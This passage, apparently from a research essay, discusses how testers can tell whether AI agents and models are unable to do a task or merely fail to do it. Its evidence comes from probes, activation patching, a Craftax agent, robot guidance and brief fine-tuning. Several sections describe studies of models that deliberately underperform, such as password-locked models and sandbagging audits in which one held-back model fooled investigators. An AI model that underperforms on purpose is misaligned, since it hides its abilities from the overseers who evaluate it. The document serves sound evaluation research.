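A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. The tester records activations in many situations, labels each one with the fact, such as the requested object or the next move, and trains the probe on some of the examples. If the probe predicts the labels of the remaining examples well, the activations contain information about that fact, though the network may not use it.

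In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a wide gap between what robot models encode and what they do. They asked four models for a different visible object in a familiar simulated scene. The robots went for the scene's original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of runs and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Yet in the two models they probed, one of them π0.5, a linear probe identified the requested object almost perfectly.

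This result is weaker evidence of an overridden ability than it seems. The probe read the activations of the instruction tokens, which included the object's name, so it would succeed even if the network only passed the word along. The result shows that training had not erased the name from those tokens, but it doesn't show that the network had found the object in the picture. Jiang, Cao and colleagues state that their analyses do not establish what causes the failure.

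They also give an example in which the request changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but attention from the name stayed on the tomato sauce. Barbecue sauce is also the object whose name failed to attract attention in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. In that case the network may well have lost track of the object, even though a probe could still read its name.

A probe is more informative when it decodes something the network had to compute. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, the language model they tested on text maps. The probes classified each square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe classified 39.1% of squares correctly, and a small neural network 75.7%. The reconstructed maps placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but located walls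 poorly.

The reconstructed maps can help explain wrong moves. If a move is bad in the real grid but would be best on the map inside the network, the model may be pursuing the right goal with a faulty map, which is an inability. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 57.9% of wrong moves would have been best on the reconstructed map.

But some wrong moves would fit the reconstructed map by chance, especially in open grids. The fit was highest in nearly open grids, at 88.4%, and lowest in grids with the most walls, at 37.4%. The model's moves matched the true grid slightly better than the reconstructed one (about 87% against 82.5%). Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal improved the match but also increased the number of moves that count as best. A better control would be to measure how often randomly chosen wrong moves fit the reconstructed map.

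They also tried patching, but copying activations at a single layer, at the tokens where the probes had read the map, didn't change the model's moves. Patching changed the moves only when they patched all the layers together, and only at the tokens that described the grid or at the one just before the answer. So the position a probe reads at one layer and token may be a copy that doesn't affect the next move.

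Arghal and colleagues also used a probe to decode the model's plans from its activations. With activations recorded after the model had reasoned about its move, the probe predicted the next move 66.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. With activations from before the reasoning, it predicted that move only 41.5% of the time but did better on longer sequences. It got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, against about 0.1% for guessing. The probe was trained on the moves the model went on to make, so it can't reveal a plan that the model formed and then abandoned. To find an overridden plan, a tester would need to train the probe on runs without a conflict and then apply it when the agent goes to the wrong place.

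### A game agent with reflexes but no goal to rewrite

If an agent stores its current goal in one place and plans towards whatever goal is stored there, a tester could write in a new goal and see whether the agent can reach it. In *Searching for Goals*, Bush looked for such a mechanism in an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps. It earns rewards for many achievements, some of which require others first. Making a pickaxe, for example, requires a crafting table, which requires wood.

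Bush trained linear probes to predict goals the agent might have, such as the next item it would gather. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that saw only the agent's input. For example, an agent that has no wood and is standing beside a tree is likely to gather wood next, which can be predicted without looking inside the network. Bush also edited the agent's activations along the directions the probes had found, but this did not make the agent pursue other goals. Editing activations had worked much better in the maze network, where changing the channels that track cheese could redirect the agent.

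Changing the weights was more successful. Bush trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, with each copy rewarded for only one thing, such as killing cows or making torches, and then transplanted the weights that had changed most back into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the copy on the new reward. Goals that need similar skills, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, shared many of these weights. When Bush transplanted two sets at once, the agent mostly pursued both goals.

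Bush interprets the results as goal-specific reflexes, in which a situation triggers an action that tends to serve one goal. Strengthening the relevant weights makes that action more likely. There was no sign of a general planner that could accept any goal. If this is right, the agent may be able to reach a subgoal it already has reflexes for when other reflexes stop overriding them. It would not be able to reach a subgoal it has no reflexes for, even if nothing competed with that subgoal.

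The evidence that the agent lacks a planner is again that researchers looked for one and didn't find it. Bush calls the findings on goal-relevant information inconclusive and notes that an agent trained on a different game does plan ahead, searching forwards from its position and backwards from the goal. The Craftax probes were also linear, and a linear probe would have missed most of the map that Arghal and colleagues found in GPT-OSS-20B.

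## Does brief training or guidance reveal an ability or create one?

Bush trained copies of the Craftax agent for another 50 million steps, a twentieth of the original agent's training, before transplanting their weights. That training may have brought out abilities the agent already had or taught it new ones. The same doubt arises whenever an agent fails a subgoal, is briefly trained on it, and then succeeds.

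### Able with a little practice

Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do it, compared with learning from scratch. Tuning can mean rewording the prompt or training on a small amount of data. They treat a goal as a capability that the model shows without any tuning. Under these definitions, an agent can be capable of tasks it doesn't do unaided.

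One of their examples shows why they want the wider sense. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When the next expression was 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" and gave the correct answer only after the user replied. It could obviously add 6 and 2, and one worked example without unknowns would probably have been enough tuning to make it answer directly.

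*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter standard. Under this standard, a model has a capability if it shows it under some reasonable prompt (one that doesn't itself supply the ability). Abilities that appear only after further training don't count.

The two standards can classify the same failure differently. Agent B, the invented maze agent from earlier, reached the side branch in only 15 of 100 runs when nothing competed with it, so it counted as unable by the stricter standard. Suppose 50 practice runs raise that to 90 of 100, while a fresh network needs 20,000 runs to do as well. By the wider standard, Agent B was then capable all along, and the runs in which it walked to the gem instead count as refusals. Anyone relying on the agent as it is needs the stricter standard. The wider one is more useful for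 choosing a remedy, because it suggests that a few demonstrations will be enough.

### How to run the test

Suppose a maze has twelve side branches. The tester briefly trains the agent on targets in eight of them and holds out the other four. The tester also gives an untrained network of the same design the same kind of training until it does equally well. The table shows four invented results.

| Runs the agent needs to reach 80% | Runs a fresh network needs | Success in the other four branches | Likely explanation |
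|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20,000 | 85% | The agent could already walk the branches, and now it follows the instruction |
| 50 | 20,000 | 10% | The agent learned eight routes, or each branch has its own obstacle |
| 15,000 | 20,000 | 80% | The training taught most of the skill |
| Never gets there | 20,000 | 10% | The training method failed on this agent |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. The agent may have learned faster than the fresh network only because it could already recognise walls and walk. It would help to also compare the agent with a network that has learned to walk to the corner but has never received coordinates. If that network learns the side-branch targets as fast as the agent does, the agent's head start didn't come from an ability to follow instructions. The comparison with a fresh network is even weaker evidence for language models, because a model trained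 on a large part of the internet will learn almost any new task in English faster than an untrained one.

A more precise approach measures how much the training put into the network. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, record how surprising each correct answer is to the model just before it trains on that answer. If the model gave the answer probability p, the surprise is −log₂ p bits. They add up the surprises and subtract what the finished model would score on the same number of new examples:

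excess description length = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L,

where ℓᵢ is the surprise at example i and L is the finished model's average surprise at new examples.

Two agents might both start with 4 bits of surprise at the correct turn and end with 1 bit. The first drops to 1 bit after a single example, so four examples give (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) − 4 × 1 = 3 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, with an average surprise of 2.5 bits, which gives 2,500 − 1,000 = 1,500 bits. The second agent absorbed 500 times as much information, even though the two agents' success rates could match both before and after training.

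*Bits That Count* applied this measure to language models of several families and sizes. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. Controlled experiments linked the difference to the models' prior knowledge. Donoway and colleagues explain that one example can be enough when a model can already produce the right kind of answer and lacks only information about which kind the user wants. For instance, "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem".

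Another way to limit what training can add is to let it change very few weights. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and one with all its weights retrained. Changing so few weights leaves little room to add a new skill. Bush's transplants were also small, but selecting and setting those weights took a lot of further training, so the transplants provide little evidence about whether the abilities were there before.

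Early gains can be misleading because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, a model often learns the required answer format first, which produces rapid improvement unrelated to the task. They recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. Their measure also depends on the training method, so the agent and its comparison networks must all be trained with the same method.

Fast learning may also reflect partial knowledge. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) taught a language model the identifiers of medical terms. The strongest predictor of how fast the model learned an identifier was latent knowledge, meaning information that it had but did not reliably produce. A partly known identifier falls between an ability that training reveals and one that it creates, and a partly learned route through a maze probably does too.

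### Cases where the answer is known

To test whether brief training reveals hidden abilities, Greenblatt and colleagues built models that performed well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. They then trained the models without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked hidden performance in the others, even when each area had its own password. This is the pattern in the first row of the table.

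The reverse inference, from fast improvement to a suppressed ability, is less safe. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify the underperformers. One correct demonstration restored full performance in every underperforming model. But some of the ordinary models also improved, and the second team classified only two of the five correctly, even with training allowed. A fast gain therefore shows that a model needed little help to perform well, but not that a goal or habit was suppressing the ability.

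Failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because a model may be holding back only on the untrained tasks. One of the underperforming models, Cedar, held back on many tasks. After training on a single science answer, it improved by 41% at tic-tac-toe, to a perfect score. Another, Oak, held back only on a set of computer-security challenges, and training on other tasks didn't improve its performance on them. The investigators wrongly concluded that Oak was an ordinary model. Similarly, a maze agent that knows every branch could fail the held-out test if its habits differ from branch to branch.

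Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, suggest looking at what the model could already produce before training, given a realistic number of attempts. They call it elicitation when training makes such behaviour more frequent, and creation when training brings new behaviour within reach. If training rewards good behaviour but keeps the model close to its starting point, the ideal result is

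new probability ∝ old probability × e^(R/β),

where R is the reward and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose the maze agent reaches the side-branch square in 1% of runs, and training gives a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.2, the odds of arriving rise from 1 in 99 by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148, and the success rate becomes 60%. The agent has learned no new route. If the old probability is zero, it stays zero whatever the reward. A tester should therefore run the agent many times before training it, because a few early arrivals make a later jump much less mysterious.

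### Two per cent of CoinRun levels

In the best-known result of this kind in game agents, Langosco and colleagues (2022) found that their CoinRun agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of training levels had it in a random place.

The coin experiment did not test brief training. Each agent learned from its own mixture of levels, and no finished agent that ignored the coin was retrained, so there was no existing skill for the 2% of levels to reveal. The experiment does bear on the related question of whether those levels mainly taught the agents what to pursue or how to reach it.

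The other 98% of levels already taught running, jumping and avoiding enemies, which suggests that the unusual levels changed the agent's goal rather than its skills. They added evidence that the coin, not the end of the level, earned the reward. But 2% of a long training run is also a lot of practice. In a run of 100,000 levels it would be 2,000, and some of those would require movements that an agent running to the right never needs, such as turning back for a coin on a ledge. The new goal probably accounts for most of the change, since the skills overlap so much, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the added practice.

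So few levels might not always be enough. If 2% of levels have an unusually placed coin and the reward for each level is between 0 and 1, an agent that ignores those coins loses at most 0.02 per level on average. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible score can therefore leave the agent's goal unchanged. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a general version of this argument and tests it in three mazes. In two of the mazes, agents given ordinary training kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, the threshold was about 1%. The 2% figure from CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

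To test whether the skill was already there, someone could take an agent trained only with coins at the end of the level and train it on 50 more levels with coins elsewhere, but still on its way to the right. The test levels would require the agent to turn back to reach the coin. If it collected those coins too, it would have learned a new goal and pursued it with skills it already had.

### Guidance that leaves the robot's weights alone

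Because training changes the agent, it can always have taught something. Counterfactual action guidance avoids most of this problem by changing how the robot's movements are calculated and leaving the policy's weights alone. Fang and colleagues compare the movement the policy predicts with the instruction, a_cond, and a movement predicted from the camera images alone, a_uncond. The difference is the instruction's effect, which they multiply by ω:

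a = a_uncond + ω × (a_cond − a_uncond).

Setting ω = 1 gives the policy's normal movement. Suppose positive numbers point towards the requested object and negative ones towards the object of the old task. If the images alone give −1.0 and adding the instruction shifts that by 0.8 to −0.2, the robot still goes the wrong way. With ω = 1.5, the setting for π0.5, the movement becomes −1.0 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the robot turns towards the requested object. If the instruction doesn't shift the movement at all, raising ω has no effect.

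The image-only prediction can come from the same policy run without the instruction, which needs no extra training, or from a separately trained vision-only model. The table gives averages over the four groups of LIBERO-CF tasks.

| Model | Guidance | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0.5 | Same policy, no instruction | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
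| π0.5 | Vision-only model | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| π0 | None | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0 | Vision-only model | 37.3% | 10.4% | 25.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Vision-only model | 11.3% | 2.1% | 41.0% |

The vision-only model never receives an instruction, so it can't have taught π0.5 what the new requests mean. The extra successes must draw on abilities that π0.5 already had. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't create a skill that is entirely missing. This limit is useful to testers because it makes a gain from guidance easier to interpret than a gain from training.

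Guidance was much better at stopping the old task than at producing the requested one. For OpenVLA-OFT, completions of the old task fell by 37.6 points, while completions of the requested task rose by 1.7. Strong guidance also makes the robot's movements less accurate, so it may have caused some of the remaining failures. We therefore can't assume that almost all of them are inabilities.

The removal test used the same instructions as one of the four groups, so their results can be compared directly. On those instructions, guidance with the vision-only model raised π0.5's success by 7 points, while removing the competing object had raised it by 30. For π0, the gains were about 2 and 17 points. A small gain from guidance can therefore show that some failures were refusals, but it doesn't set an upper limit on how many were. Some refusals may remain because guidance also strengthens habits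 tied to the instruction, as it did with the alphabet soup.

Fang and colleagues also combined guidance with a small amount of training on a physical robot. They trained each version of π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of a scene's main task and zero, one or two of each rarer task. In ten runs of each of four rarer tasks, the model without guidance succeeded in 3 of 40 runs with no demonstrations of those tasks, 8 with one of each and 22 with two. With guidance, it succeeded in 8, 20 and 30.

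Two of those tasks used the same cup, which the robot had to put on a plate or in a basket. Without any demonstration of the plate task, guidance raised success from 3 to 8 runs in 10, so π0.5 could already do much of it. On the basket task, the robot succeeded in 0 runs in 10 with or without guidance. Two demonstrations then raised success to 8 in 10. Two demonstrations are very little practice for a new skill, so the robot probably could already make most of the required movements and learned from the demonstrations to connect them with the instruction. A tester who had tried only guidance would have concluded that the robot couldn't do the basket task.

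### When no improvement means little

Reward-based training is especially likely to miss an ability that a habit hides. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with rewards, describes a run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps. The method learns from differences between attempts at the same task, and every attempt had failed, so it had nothing to learn from. The model in that run could not do the task. However, a maze agent that can navigate the side branch perfectly but always walks to the corner would also get zero reward every time. It might even learn more slowly than a fresh network, which would sometimes enter the branch by chance. Greenblatt and colleagues saw reward training slow down or fail when a model's visible performance was too poor, although they knew the ability was there.

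Demonstrations avoid this problem if they are good enough and the model can imitate them. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, the locked models often stayed far below their hidden level, no matter how many answers they trained on. On one task, explaining mistakes in code, even correct reference answers left a large gap. The gap nearly closed when they used answers from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate. In the maze, demonstrations from a planner that hugs the walls might likewise work less well than recorded runs from an agent that moves like the one being tested.

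A failed method may also work once someone applies it differently. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared ways of recovering abilities hidden behind passwords. Fine-tuning worked best, while activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the network's internal values, was ineffective. But in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), steering matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven locked models, using a more careful choice of where and how to change those values. Fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations is still the most widely used approach, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

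An agent's failure to improve after brief training or guidance is weak evidence of inability if the agent never succeeded during training, if the demonstrations were poor or came from a different task, or if the tester tried only one method. The evidence is stronger if the agent learns the subgoal from good demonstrations no faster than a network trained from scratch.

It is stronger still if the same procedure has found a hidden ability in a similar agent. A tester could train a second maze agent to walk the side branches when the floor is blue and to go to the corner otherwise, then check whether brief training on ordinary floors brings out the ability. Success would show that the procedure can work, but perhaps only on easy cases. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models that had the password built in from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations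 as models that acquired it afterwards. A habit that an agent has practised throughout its training may be harder still to undo.
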